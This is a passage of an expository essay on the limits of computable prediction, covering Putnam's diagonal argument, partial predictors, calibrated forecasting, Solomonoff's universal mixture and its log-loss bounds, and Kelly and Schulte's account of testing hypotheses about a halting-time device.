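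A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated the beginning. But a predictor that learns *every* computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence on which all its guesses are wrong would also have a complexity below n. Letting the predictor toss coins does not help, because a program can estimate how likely each guess is and make the less likely one the next entry.

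Legg also describes a predictor that learns all these sequences and is only slightly more complex than n. It contains the number of programs of length up to n that print forever. To predict the entry after the first k, it runs all programs of length up to n side by side until that number of them have printed k + 1 digits. It then picks one whose first k digits match the sequence so far and predicts that program's next digit. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 digits. The count replaces a long list of answers, as the number 617 did for the first thousand programs.

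Legg also proved that for any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a bound such that, for every n above it, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search the system's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. Apart from a fixed amount of text, this program would need only the number n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits to write. For large n, the predictor would then be simpler than the previous theorem allows. He estimates that the bound is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

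He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. However, the sequences that require a complex predictor are so slow to compute that no real computer could generate them very far. This follows because one simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth entry within 2^n steps for all large enough n. It runs all programs of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts with one that matches the entries seen so far, which makes it far too slow to be practical.

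### Predictors that sometimes give no answer

The three steps work only if the predictor answers at every stage. Belot calls a predictor total if it gives an answer for every finite record, and merely partial if it runs forever on some records.

In 1975 Podnieks described a partial predictor whose error rate goes to zero on every computable sequence. Given a record of n entries, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one reproduces the whole record and prints a further entry, which becomes its guess. If the Nth program generates the sequence, the predictor always gives an answer once the record has 2^N entries. Each program can cause at most one wrong guess, because after that it no longer matches the record. So after n entries, there are at most about 2^N + log₂ n wrong or missing guesses. For N = 10, that is at most about 1,044 failures in the first million entries,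 or 0.1%.

Putnam's three steps cannot produce a sequence on which this predictor fails. If the predictor answered at every stage, the steps would generate a computable sequence on which all its guesses were wrong, which is impossible because its error rate goes to zero on every computable sequence. So at some stage the predictor runs forever, and the program building the sequence never gets past that stage. For a total predictor, which always answers, the three steps always produce a computable sequence on which every guess is wrong.

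No computable predictor, even a partial one, makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence. But a partial predictor can achieve this on some collections of sequences where no total predictor can. Belot's example is the collection of self-describing sequences. Each starts with some number of zeros and then a 1, and the number of zeros is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. A partial predictor can guess 0 until the 1 appears, which is its only mistake, and then run the program with that number to predict the rest.

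No total predictor learns all the self-describing sequences. If a total predictor learns a sequence, that sequence is a finite opening followed by the predictor's guesses. One program can therefore list every sequence the predictor learns, by taking each possible opening and continuing it with the predictor's guesses. No such list contains all the self-describing sequences. Someone who follows Putnam's advice and tries the sequences on a computable list in order has the same limitation, since she learns exactly the sequences on her list.

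A computable Bayesian always has a probability for the next entry, but it may be very close to 1/2. Belot shows that such a Bayesian can imitate any predictor, total or partial. She starts with a probability of 1/2 and runs the predictor. If it answers after k steps, she moves her probability towards its answer by 1/10^(k+1). If it never answers, she stays at 1/2. A program can calculate her probability to any precision because late answers change it very little. Whenever the predictor guesses correctly, she considers the right entry more likely than not.

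Greater confidence would restrict what she can learn. Suppose that on every sequence in some collection, her probability for the actual next entry approaches 1. Belot proves that there is a computable threshold between 1/2 and 1 that her probability for a 0 never equals. A program can therefore always determine which side of the threshold her probability is on, and guess 0 if it is above and 1 if it is below. This program is a total predictor that learns the whole collection. So no computable Bayesian becomes confident of the right answers on all the self-describing sequences. If she learns all of them, then for any positive margin, there is a self-describing sequence on which her probabilities come within that margin of 1/2 infinitely often.

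She may also have to ignore the fact that the sequence is computable, even if she is sure of it. If her prior is computable and gives the computable sequences a total probability of 1, she cannot learn every self-describing sequence.

### Predicting an uncomputable sequence

The statistician Mark Schervish observed in 1985, in a remark Sterkenburg quotes, that nature need not be "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The person's box may be free of those restrictions. Suppose she types in the programs on a fixed list, one by one, and tries to predict the lamps.

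If a computable predictor made only finitely many mistakes, the sequence of lamps would be computable. Let m be the position of the last mistake. A program could store the first m entries and print them, then repeatedly run the predictor on everything printed so far and print its guess. All the guesses after position m are right, so the program would print the whole sequence. The sequence is computable if such a program exists, even if nobody knows m. If the predictor is partial, m can be the last position at which it made a mistake or gave no answer.

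On an uncomputable sequence, every computable predictor gives a wrong answer or no answer infinitely often. Similarly, a computable forecaster that assigns probabilities will infinitely often give the entry that actually comes next a probability of 1/2 or less. If that probability were above 1/2 from some point on, a program could calculate it precisely enough each time to determine which entry was more likely and print that entry, so the sequence would be computable.

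The mistakes can still be very rare. For example, a sequence could contain the entries of the halting sequence, in order, at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zeros everywhere else. This sequence is uncomputable because the halting sequence is, yet someone who always guesses 0 makes at most 20 mistakes in the first million entries and at most 30 in the first billion. Her error rate goes to zero, but she has learned nothing about the halting problem, because she guesses that every program runs forever and is wrong about each one that stops.

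Fair coin tosses are much harder to predict. By the law of large numbers, any total computable predictor is right about half the time in the long run, with probability 1. There are only countably many such predictors, so with probability 1 this holds for all of them at once. Even if the person knew that a sequence was uncomputable, she would not know how often a good predictor would be wrong, because the long-run error rate could be anything from zero to one half.

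### Computable hypotheses with an uncomputable limit

A reasoner may run into an uncomputable sequence even when she considers only computable hypotheses. In *Computable universal online learning*, Kalociński and Steifer (2025) study a game in which an opponent reveals 0s and 1s one at a time and a learner guesses each one in advance. The players agree on a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a 0 or 1 to every position. The opponent can switch hypotheses during the game, as long as everything she has revealed so far agrees with at least one hypothesis in the class. The learner succeeds if she makes only finitely many mistakes however the opponent plays.

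Kalociński and Steifer prove that for some classes of hypotheses a successful strategy exists but no program can carry one out, even though a program can list all the hypotheses. They start with a tree, a set of finite strings that contains every prefix of each of its members. A program can check whether a given string belongs to the tree. The tree has only countably many infinite branches, and at least one of them is uncomputable. Each hypothesis is a string from the tree followed by endless zeros, so it is computable.

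The opponent can nevertheless follow the uncomputable branch. At each stage, what she has revealed agrees with a hypothesis in the class, but the whole sequence is uncomputable, so a computable learner must make infinitely many mistakes or get stuck. The learner fails in this game only because it is computable. The opponent can produce only countably many sequences, so a learner with no computational limits could succeed by going through them in order and using the earliest one that still fits.

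This cannot happen if some strategy guarantees a fixed maximum number of mistakes. Kalociński and Steifer cite earlier results showing that, if such a strategy exists for a class that a program can list, some program also guarantees a fixed maximum for that class.

They also consider an opponent whose sequence need not fit any hypothesis in the class. The learner can now toss coins, and her expected number of mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis in the class must grow more slowly than the number of guesses. A program can do this exactly when some total computable predictor succeeds in the original game. A partial predictor might not be enough, because it may run forever on a sequence that fits no hypothesis in the class.

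### Calibrated forecasts

Someone who cannot predict each entry might still hope to give probabilities that match the frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days when her forecast is close to 30%, and likewise for every other value. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster must be certain, according to her own prior, that she will be calibrated. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior is calibrated on every sequence. In his proof, the real probability of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it.

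*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives a simpler example in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. There must be infinitely many days with forecasts below 50%, infinitely many with forecasts of 50% or more, or both. Within any such infinite group, the frequency of rain differs from the average forecast by at least 50 percentage points. If a program prints the forecasts as exact fractions, this sequence is computable too.

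This example requires the weather to depend on the forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who can randomise her forecasts can be calibrated on any sequence, to within any margin. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual setting, in which an opponent chooses the weather and can see everything the forecaster does except her random draws.

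One method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster tracks whether each value has been too low or too high so far. A forecast of 0% can never have been too high, and a forecast of 100% can never have been too low. So there must be two neighbouring values, such as 40% and 50%, where the lower has not been too high and the upper has not been too low. She chooses between them at random, giving a smaller chance to the one with the larger accumulated error. Rain increases the lower value's error and reduces the upper one's, and a dry day does the reverse. With suitable odds, these effects nearly cancel on average whatever the opponent chooses. The remaining error is no larger than roughly the gap between neighbouring values, so a finer scale makes it smaller.

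The method works equally well on computable and uncomputable sequences. The forecaster can still be a program that takes the random draws as an additional input. But if the program generates the draws itself, another program can reproduce them and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

V'yugin proved that if the possible forecasts are never closer together than a distance Δ, an opponent can keep the calibration error from settling below Δ/4. To remove the error completely, the forecaster has to keep reducing the distance between possible forecasts.

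Forecasts can also fail when someone checks them only on selected days, such as those that follow two days of rain. V'yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, describes a program that uses coin tosses and, with probability as close to 1 as desired, generates an infinite sequence that defeats every computable randomised forecaster who gives a forecast every day and does not rely on her own past draws. For each such forecaster, some computable rule picks out days on which she is badly calibrated. Her error on those days, averaged over all days so far, keeps returning to about 1/16 or more. Oakes needed a different sequence for each forecaster, but this one works against all of them. The sequence must be uncomputable, because a forecaster with a program for it could correctly announce 0% or 100% every day.

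Calibration is not much of an achievement in any case. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly says 0% or 100% each day. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that calibration is no evidence of expertise, since anyone can achieve it. They recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, while the other gets a perfect score of zero by separating rainy days from dry ones. Similarly, a person could give calibrated forecasts of the lamps on her box without being able to tell which programs ever stop.

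## Predicting as well as any computable rival in any world

No computable method predicts every sequence well, but a forecaster could try to do about as well as the best computable method on any given sequence. Sterkenburg compares this aim with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, and tried to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a forecasting method that comes close to succeeding whenever any computable method does. Its guarantee holds even if the sequence is uncomputable, but no program can compute the forecasts exactly.

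### The universal mixture

Suppose a forecaster has a list of rival methods, and the ith method gives a probability νᵢ(x) to each finite record x. She can give the methods positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, adding up to at most 1, and use the weighted sum

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + ...

This sum is called a mixture. To forecast a 1 after the record x, she divides ξ(x1) by ξ(x). This averages the methods' forecasts, giving more weight to the methods that assigned a higher probability to the record so far.

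Solomonoff wanted a list of all the computable probability measures, but no program can produce exactly that list, because no program can tell in every case whether another program defines a probability measure. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) describes how Leonid Levin solved this problem by lengthening the list. Levin included every assignment of probabilities that a program can approximate from below, even if the probabilities of a record's two continuations add up to less than the record's own probability. The weighted sum over this longer list is the universal mixture.

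Up to a constant factor, ξ(x) is also the probability that a universal machine's output starts with x when coin tosses supply its program. A particular program of n binary digits has probability 1/2^n, so short programs contribute more. Some programs print a few digits and then never print another, so the probabilities that the next digit is 0 and that it is 1 add up to less than 1. A forecaster can correct for this by scaling up both probabilities until they add up to 1.

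### Dominance and the log-loss bound

No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x)

The mixture has a property called dominance, which means that however long the record grows, the mixture gives it at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the ith method gives it.

Log loss turns dominance into a statement about forecasts. It charges a forecaster −log₂ p bits when she gave probability p to the entry that came next. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and zero costs infinitely many. The probability of a record is the product of the forecasts for its entries, so the total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability of x. Taking logarithms in the inequality above gives

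(loss of the mixture) ≤ (loss of the ith method) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

For example, a rival with weight 1/2^100 can never be more than 100 bits ahead of the mixture. If the rival gave every entry a probability of 0.9 from the start while the mixture gave 0.5, it would gain about 0.85 bits per entry, so this could last for at most 117 entries. If the rival gave 0.51 instead, this could last for about 3,500 entries. Over a million entries, the rival's average lead is at most 0.0001 bits per entry.

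A loss of a hundred bits is small over a long record, but it can correspond to a very large difference in wealth. *Does Solomonoff always win*, an online discussion from 2011, points out that log loss also describes repeated betting at even odds. If a gambler who uses the mixture and a rival start with equal sums, and each stakes money in proportion to her probabilities, the rival can become up to 2^100 times as rich.

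The derivation assumes nothing about where the record comes from, so the bound holds for every sequence, including the lamps on the person's box. But the bound does not guarantee that the mixture's forecasts will approach those of a successful rival. Two universal mixtures with different weights stay within a fixed number of bits of each other, yet Sterkenburg notes that on some sequences their forecasts never converge.

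### What the mixture gives probability zero

The universal mixture gives probability zero to each individual uncomputable sequence, but positive probability to the set of all of them. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to think that it gives probability zero to the sequence being uncomputable.

To see why a single uncomputable sequence gets probability zero, suppose that the probability of its opening entries never fell below 1/1000, however long the opening. The probability cannot rise as the opening gets longer, so it eventually stays within a narrow range, say between 1/1000 and 1.2/1000. From then on, adding the correct next entry always leaves a probability of at least 1/1000. The two possible next entries cannot both have more than 0.7/1000, because together they would exceed 1.2/1000. A program could therefore approximate both probabilities from below, wait until one passed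 0.7/1000, and print that entry. It could repeat this forever, so the sequence would be computable after all.

But the mixture includes the fair coin, which produces an uncomputable sequence with probability 1. If the coin has weight 1/1024, the mixture gives the set of uncomputable sequences at least that probability. The mixture omits the laws whose probabilities no program can approximate from below.

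One such law is the person's coin with the uncomputable bias θ. Hutter shows that leaving it out does little harm. After a million tosses, the expected loss of the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2) is only about ten bits more than that of someone who knows θ exactly. The rule is computable, so it is on the list, and the mixture's expected loss exceeds the rule's by at most a fixed number of bits.

This is slightly weaker than convergence of the mixture's forecasts to θ. In *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether the forecasts converge with probability 1 for every uncomputable bias. The log-loss bound implies that the average squared error goes to zero, but it allows occasional large errors to continue forever. If any biases are exceptions, one drawn at random has probability zero of being among them. This is because the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2) describes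 a computable process in which someone draws a bias at random and then tosses the coin, and the mixture's forecasts converge to those of any computable process with probability 1. A particular bias such as θ could still be an exception.

### Computable methods in an uncomputable world

In the online discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) objected that Solomonoff's approach assumes, without good reason, that the universe is computable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, replied that the aim is to match any computable probability distribution that someone might apply to the universe. Even if a person believes that her world is uncomputable and reasons accordingly, her forecasts are already on the mixture's list as long as her reasoning is computable. On this view, the items on the list are forecasting methods, and the argument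 relies on the Church-Turing thesis about methods, not on the physical thesis about the world.

We can test this argument with an imaginary orb that displays the binary digits of Chaitin's constant. The constant is the probability that a universal machine eventually stops when its program is chosen by fair coin tosses. Like θ, it encodes the answers to the halting problem, but in the most compact form possible. Someone who knows its first n digits can run all programs side by side, adding 1/2^m to a total whenever a program of m digits stops. Once the total reaches the value of the known digits, any program of up to n digits that is still running will never stop, because stopping would push the total above the constant.

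The digits of Chaitin's constant are random in the strict sense that no computable gambler can win without limit by betting on them at fair odds. A person who correctly believes that the orb shows this constant therefore can't forecast its digits much better than someone who thinks they are coin tosses. The mixture predicts them about as well as either person.

Her belief might still help her forecast other things. For instance, she could use the digits to find out whether a program that searches for a proof of some conjecture will ever stop, and so predict whether mathematicians can ever find a proof. But a program that takes the orb's digits as input can follow the same procedure, so it is on the mixture's list too. The procedure also takes far too long to be much use, since the time it needs grows faster than any computable function of n.

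As a simpler example, suppose two orbs display the same uncomputable digits, and the record alternates between them, with the second orb always repeating what the first has just shown. One computable rival gives 50% to each possible digit from the first orb and then predicts with certainty that the second will match. If this rival has weight 1/2^20, the mixture's total loss can never exceed the rival's by more than 20 bits. A forecaster who kept treating the matches as coincidences would lose an extra bit on every pair, so the mixture must learn that the orbs agree, even though no program can compute the digits.

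The guarantee applies only if the mixture's record includes everything the rival sees. A participant in *Does Solomonoff always win* imagined a person who can privately consult a box that tells her whether a program halts. To predict the orb's next digit, she could ask the box whether a program that adds up the terms of Chaitin's constant until the total passes a given fraction ever halts. She would then predict every digit with certainty, while a forecaster who sees only the orb would lose about one bit per digit. If the record also includes the lamps that show the box's answers, her method is a program applied to the record, and the bound limits her lead again. But the bound doesn't cover choosing which questions to ask the box.

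The bound also doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because a forecaster can match every computable method on a sequence where they all do badly.

### A sequence built against the mixture

Dai looked for an uncomputable sequence on which a simple program would beat the mixture by an unlimited margin. He proposed counting correct guesses, where the mixture's guess is whichever value it gives the higher probability. Someone with unlimited computing power then works out each guess and sets that entry to the opposite value.

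The mixture's guess is now wrong every time. A rival that always guesses 0 is right whenever the mixture guesses 1. This must happen infinitely often, because if the mixture guessed only 0 from some point on, every later bit would be 1, and the mixture would soon give a high probability to another 1 and guess 1. So the rival's lead in correct guesses grows without limit.

Yudkowsky replied that the guarantee concerns log loss, by which the mixture does almost as well as a fair coin. The mixture gives each actual entry a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per entry, while a forecaster who always says 50% loses exactly one. If the fair coin has weight 1/2^10 in the mixture, the mixture's extra losses never total more than ten bits. Giving the actual entry a probability of 0.4 adds 0.32 bits to the loss, so the mixture can give a probability that low at most 31 times. Its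 forecasts must therefore approach 50%, and its guesses depend on smaller and smaller differences.

Under log loss, the rival that always predicts 0 loses infinitely many bits at the first 1 if it gives each 0 a probability of 1. Another rival could give 0 a probability of 0.6 every time. If 60% of a long record were zeros, this rival would lose only about 0.97 bits per entry, and its lead over the mixture would eventually exceed the bound. The same reasoning rules out any other lasting imbalance, so the proportion of zeros must approach one half. Always predicting 0 is therefore right about half the time, by luck, while the mixture's guess is never right.

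The score that matters depends on what the forecaster has to do. A forecaster who can report a probability of 50% loses almost nothing, but one who must choose between two doors, with a tiger behind the wrong one, can't split her choice. She can instead guess at random, using the mixture's probabilities. If the fair coin has weight 1/2^10 in the mixture, her expected number of mistakes exceeds half the entries by fewer than four. This works because the sequence depends on the mixture's probabilities and not on her random draws.

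In worlds with a computable law, the two scores largely agree. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite the result that if a forecaster who knows the law expects to make E mistakes, one who uses the mixture expects to make at most E plus a multiple of √E. This result does not hold in every uncomputable world, and Dai's sequence is a counterexample.

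Random guessing does not help when one choice has lasting consequences. *Does Solomonoff always win* includes a game in which the player chooses +1 or −1 once, and then the world chooses +1 or −1. If the choices match, she wins a dollar in every later round, and otherwise she loses a dollar in every later round. However she chooses, the world can pick a number she had at most a 50% chance of choosing, so she can't expect to come out ahead. A simple program that always chooses that number wins a dollar in every later round.

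### Bets on busy-beaver numbers

Dai also looked for an example without a hostile opponent, and used the busy-beaver numbers. In one version of the definition, BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any program of up to n bits that eventually stops. These numbers eventually outgrow every computable function. A program that could calculate a number at least as large as BB(n) for each n could solve the halting problem by running programs for that many steps.

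Suppose a person believes the next entry will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a ticket pays BB(101) dollars if that happens. BB(101) is at least as large as BB(100), so even without knowing either number, she can prove the ticket is worth at least a dollar on average. Dai argued that 1/BB(100) should count as her real degree of belief, even though she can't write it as an ordinary fraction, and that the mixture need not do as well as people with such beliefs.

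But in this example her method is still on the mixture's list. BB(100) is a single whole number, so some program prints it, even if nobody knows which one. Dai needed an infinite sequence of such numbers to describe a method that is not on the list.

His next example is a game played on a sequence of BB(1) ones, a 0, BB(2) ones, a 0, BB(4) ones, a 0, and so on. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays one dollar if the entry is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 always pays 1/2^100 of a dollar. A person who knows how the sequence works can see that she should bet on 1 in all but a few early rounds, because the runs of ones soon become so long that the payments during one run add up to far more than a dollar.

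Someone who uses the mixture to maximise her expected payment bets on 0 whenever the mixture gives it a probability above 1/2^100. After each 0, a short program can pick out certain later rounds, such as the one where the current run becomes exactly twice as long as the previous run. The mixture gives 0 a probability above 1/2^100 in those rounds, so she bets on 0 and wins nothing. When a 0 arrives, a program would generally need more than 100 extra digits to pick out that round, so she bets on 1 and misses it. This happens in every later run, and by Dai's argument she falls behind the person who always bets on 1 by an amount that grows without limit.

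This is consistent with the log-loss bound because the game and log loss penalize mistakes differently. A forecaster who is almost certain of a 1 in every round loses many bits under log loss whenever a 0 arrives, but in the game she never misses out on more than one dollar. Dai also described a slower sequence, in which each number is the smallest that no program of 100 digits or fewer can produce from the earlier ones. With this sequence, the losing bets do not become so rare.

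Dai concluded that a computable person can act on probabilities that she can't compute, as long as she can prove that one choice is better than another. He admitted that she may face decisions where she can't prove that either option is better, and that he had no theory of how to make them. Abram Demski, another participant, preferred to call such probabilities incompletely specified, because the person's logic proves only some of the facts about them.

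### Learning the computable part of a sequence

A sequence can be partly predictable, like the record of the two orbs. The log-loss bound alone does not guarantee that the mixture learns to predict the matches. If the mixture did better than 50% on the first orb's digits, those gains could offset the losses from endless mistakes about the second orb's digits.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that this does not happen if the forecaster scales up the mixture's probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a program, given any record, either predicts the next entry or passes, and on the actual sequence it makes infinitely many predictions, all of them right. Then the scaled mixture's probability for the correct entry approaches 1 on the entries the program predicts, whatever the other entries are.

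Without the scaling, the result can fail even when every second entry simply repeats the one before. Lattimore and colleagues constructed such a sequence for which the unscaled mixture's probability for the repeated entry does not approach 1. Their construction uses records after which the mixture gives most of its probability to there being no further entries. A forecaster could still use the unscaled mixture to pick out the right entry, because the mixture's probability for that entry never falls below a fixed positive number.

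The theorem implies that the scaled mixture would learn to predict some of the person's lamps. Many programs on her list are copies of earlier programs with a harmless extra command at the start. A rule can recognise these copies, predict the same lamp as for the original, and make no prediction for other programs. If the box is a halting device, the rule is always right, so the mixture becomes almost certain about the copies. This doesn't require working out whether any of the originals stops.

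The program must announce its passes, though. A method that runs each program on the list and predicts a green lamp when that program stops would never be wrong, but it would run forever, without announcing a pass, on every program that never stops. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such methods but left the question open.

Lattimore and colleagues gave a practical reason to care about partly predictable sequences. A record might consist of images of handwritten characters, each followed by the correct letter. There may be no computable law for which images appear, but a simple rule may determine the letter from the image. The theorem shows that the scaled mixture would learn such a rule, but not how quickly. It also requires the rule to be exact. They left open what happens if the predictable part follows a computable law of chance.

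Garrabrant's other question in *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* is of this kind. In a sequence of coin tosses, the odd-numbered entries are fair, while an opponent who has seen all the earlier entries chooses the even-numbered ones in an uncomputable way. Garrabrant asked whether the mixture's forecasts for the fair tosses approach 50%. The question is difficult because the opponent can increase the mixture's weight on methods that forecast those tosses badly, by choosing even-numbered entries that the same methods predict well.

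### No program can run the mixture

So far the forecaster has used the exact probabilities of the universal mixture, which no computable reasoner can calculate. If a program could calculate them, Putnam's argument would give a computable sequence on which the forecaster always assigned the actual next entry a probability of at most 1/2. As Leike and Hutter explain, the mixture's probability for the first t entries would then be at most 1/2^t. But dominance keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, because the sequence is on the list.

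Leike and Hutter also worked out how far from computable the mixture is. A program can approximate the probability of a record from below, by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one whose output starts with that record. A forecast is harder to approximate because it is the ratio of two such probabilities. Finding a new program may raise only the bottom of the ratio, which lowers the forecast, or both the top and the bottom, which can raise it. Leike and Hutter proved that forecasts are limit-computable, but that no program can approximate them all from below or all from above. Someone who stops the calculation early therefore has no general way to tell how far off her forecast is. Scaling the probabilities doesn't change the forecasts' level of difficulty.

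If the person's box is a halting device, she could use it to calculate the forecasts to any precision. She would then never fall more than a fixed number of bits behind any computable rival. But Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's argument also applies to methods that use a halting device, so she could fall behind a rival with a similar box by a margin that grows without limit.

Without a box, she has to decide when to stop the calculation and use the current approximation. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes this decision, her whole method is computable, so there are computable sequences that it never learns to predict. If no program can make the decision, she can't carry out the method.

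Approximation also undermines a common defence of the mixture. There are many universal mixtures, because the weights depend on the choice of programming language. After ten zeros, two mixtures may disagree about whether the next bit is more likely to be a zero or a one. Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as the record grows. If the data come from a computable probability measure, both mixtures' forecasts converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other.

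Computable approximations have no such guarantee. Suppose the person and her neighbour approximate universal mixtures based on different languages. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence on which the person's forecasts for the actual entry never rise much above 1/2. Her neighbour's approximation may include the program that generates this sequence. If it does, his forecasts approach certainty, and the two will continue to disagree however much data they see.

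They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to leave out the same computable sequences. But then they would be assuming more than that the world is computable, and the universal mixture was meant to make such further assumptions unnecessary. The person might instead say that the universal mixture represents her real beliefs and that her program only approximates them. A computable reasoner cannot give this answer, because its beliefs are by definition the outputs of a program.

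### A list of rivals that a program can run

Sterkenburg states the log-loss bound for any countable list of methods, so it does not depend on the universal mixture. A computable reasoner can choose a list that a program can run, even an infinite one. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the methods after the nth have a combined weight of 1/2^n, so a program can calculate the mixture to any precision from finitely many methods. She should include the fair coin so that no record gets probability zero. On every sequence, computable or not, her log loss then exceeds that of the ith method on her list by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, where wᵢ is that method's weight.

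Even a bounded reasoner can do this. For example, she could list all programs of up to 20 binary digits, of which there are about two million, and give them equal weights. If a program takes more than one second to make a forecast, or prints something that isn't a probability, she counts its forecast as 50%. She will then never be more than about 21 bits behind the best program on her list. Over a million lamps, that is an average of at most about 0.00002 bits per lamp. But running two million programs for a second each takes 24 days on a single processor. With programs of up to 100 digits, the bound would rise only to about 101 bits, but each forecast would take far longer than the age of the universe.

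A rival that is not on her list can still beat her by a margin that grows without limit. Her whole method is a program, so Putnam's three steps produce a computable sequence on which she loses at least one bit per entry. The program that generates this sequence predicts it perfectly, but it is too slow or too long to be on her list.

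## Testing a hypothesis whose predictions no program can derive

Even if the person cannot forecast the lamps on her box, she may want to find out whether it is a halting device. An obvious test is to work out what the lamp should show for each program in turn, compare that with what it does show, and reject the hypothesis at the first mismatch. Kelly and Schulte associate this method with Karl Popper, a philosopher who thought that science advances by refuting theories. A computer could use this method only if it could derive every prediction.

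There seems to be a simple argument that a computer can't test a theory without deriving its predictions. If the computer derives no prediction for some observation, it has to guess whether the observation agrees with the theory, and either guess could be wrong. If it derives a wrong prediction, it may reject the theory over an observation that fits it, or keep the theory after an observation that contradicts it. A program can store corrections for finitely many such failures, but if no program can derive all the theory's predictions, every program will fail infinitely often.

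Kelly and Schulte proved that the conclusion is false. The argument assumes that the computer must judge each observation as it arrives, by comparing it with a prediction. But the computer can also use an observation as a clue about what to check, and postpone judgement until more observations arrive.

### Certainty and the limit

A test method refutes a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually outputs "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false, and verifies it with certainty if it eventually outputs "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example "all ravens are black". One white raven refutes this, but no number of black ravens verifies it, because the next raven could still be white. Kelly and Schulte attribute this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. By the same argument, even a method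 with unlimited computing power can't verify with certainty a hypothesis that fixes all the observations in advance, as long as more than one observation is possible.

Weaker standards do not require certainty. A method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if its answers settle on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis is false, the answers may settle on "false" or keep changing forever. A method refutes a hypothesis in the limit if its answers settle on "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false.

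One hypothesis is that only finitely many of the box's lamps will be green. The person can verify this in the limit by answering "false" after each green lamp and "true" after each red one. But no method can refute it in the limit, as Kelly and Schulte show with an imaginary opponent who controls the observations. The opponent lights the red lamp whenever the method's latest answer is "false" and the green lamp otherwise. If the answers settle on "false", only finitely many lamps are green, so the method has rejected a true hypothesis. If they don't, infinitely many are green, so the method has failed to refute a false one. This hypothesis makes no definite prediction about any particular lamp, so a hypothesis can be hard to test even when its predictions are easy to derive.

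| Standard | If the hypothesis is true | If the hypothesis is false | Form of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification with certainty | Method eventually answers "true" | Method never answers "true" | There exists... |
| Refutation with certainty | Method never answers "false" | Method eventually answers "false" | For all... |
| Verification in the limit | Answers settle on "true" | Answers don't settle on "true" | There exists... for all... |
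| Refutation in the limit | Answers don't settle on "false" | Answers settle on "false" | For all... there exists... |

The last column matches each standard to a level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a result that Kelly and Schulte credit to Gold and Putnam. A program can meet a standard exactly when the hypothesis has the form shown. The quantifiers in each form range over whole numbers and are followed by a condition that a program can check from finitely many observations. To decide a hypothesis with certainty, a method must both verify and refute it with certainty, so the hypothesis must have both of the matching forms. The same holds for deciding in the limit.

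### A device that reports halting times

Suppose the person finds another device, which displays a number whenever she types in a program. She wants to test the hypothesis that it is a halting-time device, meaning that the number is always the step at which the program stops, or 0 if it never stops. No program can derive all the numbers that this hypothesis predicts, because they would reveal which programs stop.

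A program can still refute the hypothesis with certainty. The person types in the programs on her list one after another. If the display shows 5,000, she runs the program for 5,000 steps and checks that it stops at exactly that step. If the display shows 0, she starts the program and leaves it running alongside all the others that got a 0. She answers "false" as soon as a check fails or one of the running programs stops.

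If the display is always right, this never happens. If it shows a wrong positive number, she finds the mistake after running the program for that many steps. If it wrongly shows 0, she finds the mistake when the program eventually stops. She never has to predict what the display will show, because she uses the number shown to decide how long to run each program.

She cannot verify the hypothesis with certainty, because the next number might be wrong and because a program that got a 0 might still stop. The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks these are essentially the same problem. On his faculty page, *Kevin Kelly*, he compares seeing only black ravens to watching a cursor blink for an hour while a program runs, since an answer could appear in the next second. In *Uncomputability* (2004), he recommends handling both problems with a method that converges to the truth without ever indicating when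 it has done so. She can answer "true" until she finds a mistake and "false" from then on, which decides the hypothesis in the limit with at most one change of answer.

In practice, she would soon have to leave some answers unchecked, as any bounded reasoner would. Halting times can be as large as the busy-beaver numbers, so a correct display would sometimes show a number of steps that no physical computer could run.

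### Why two lamps are harder to test

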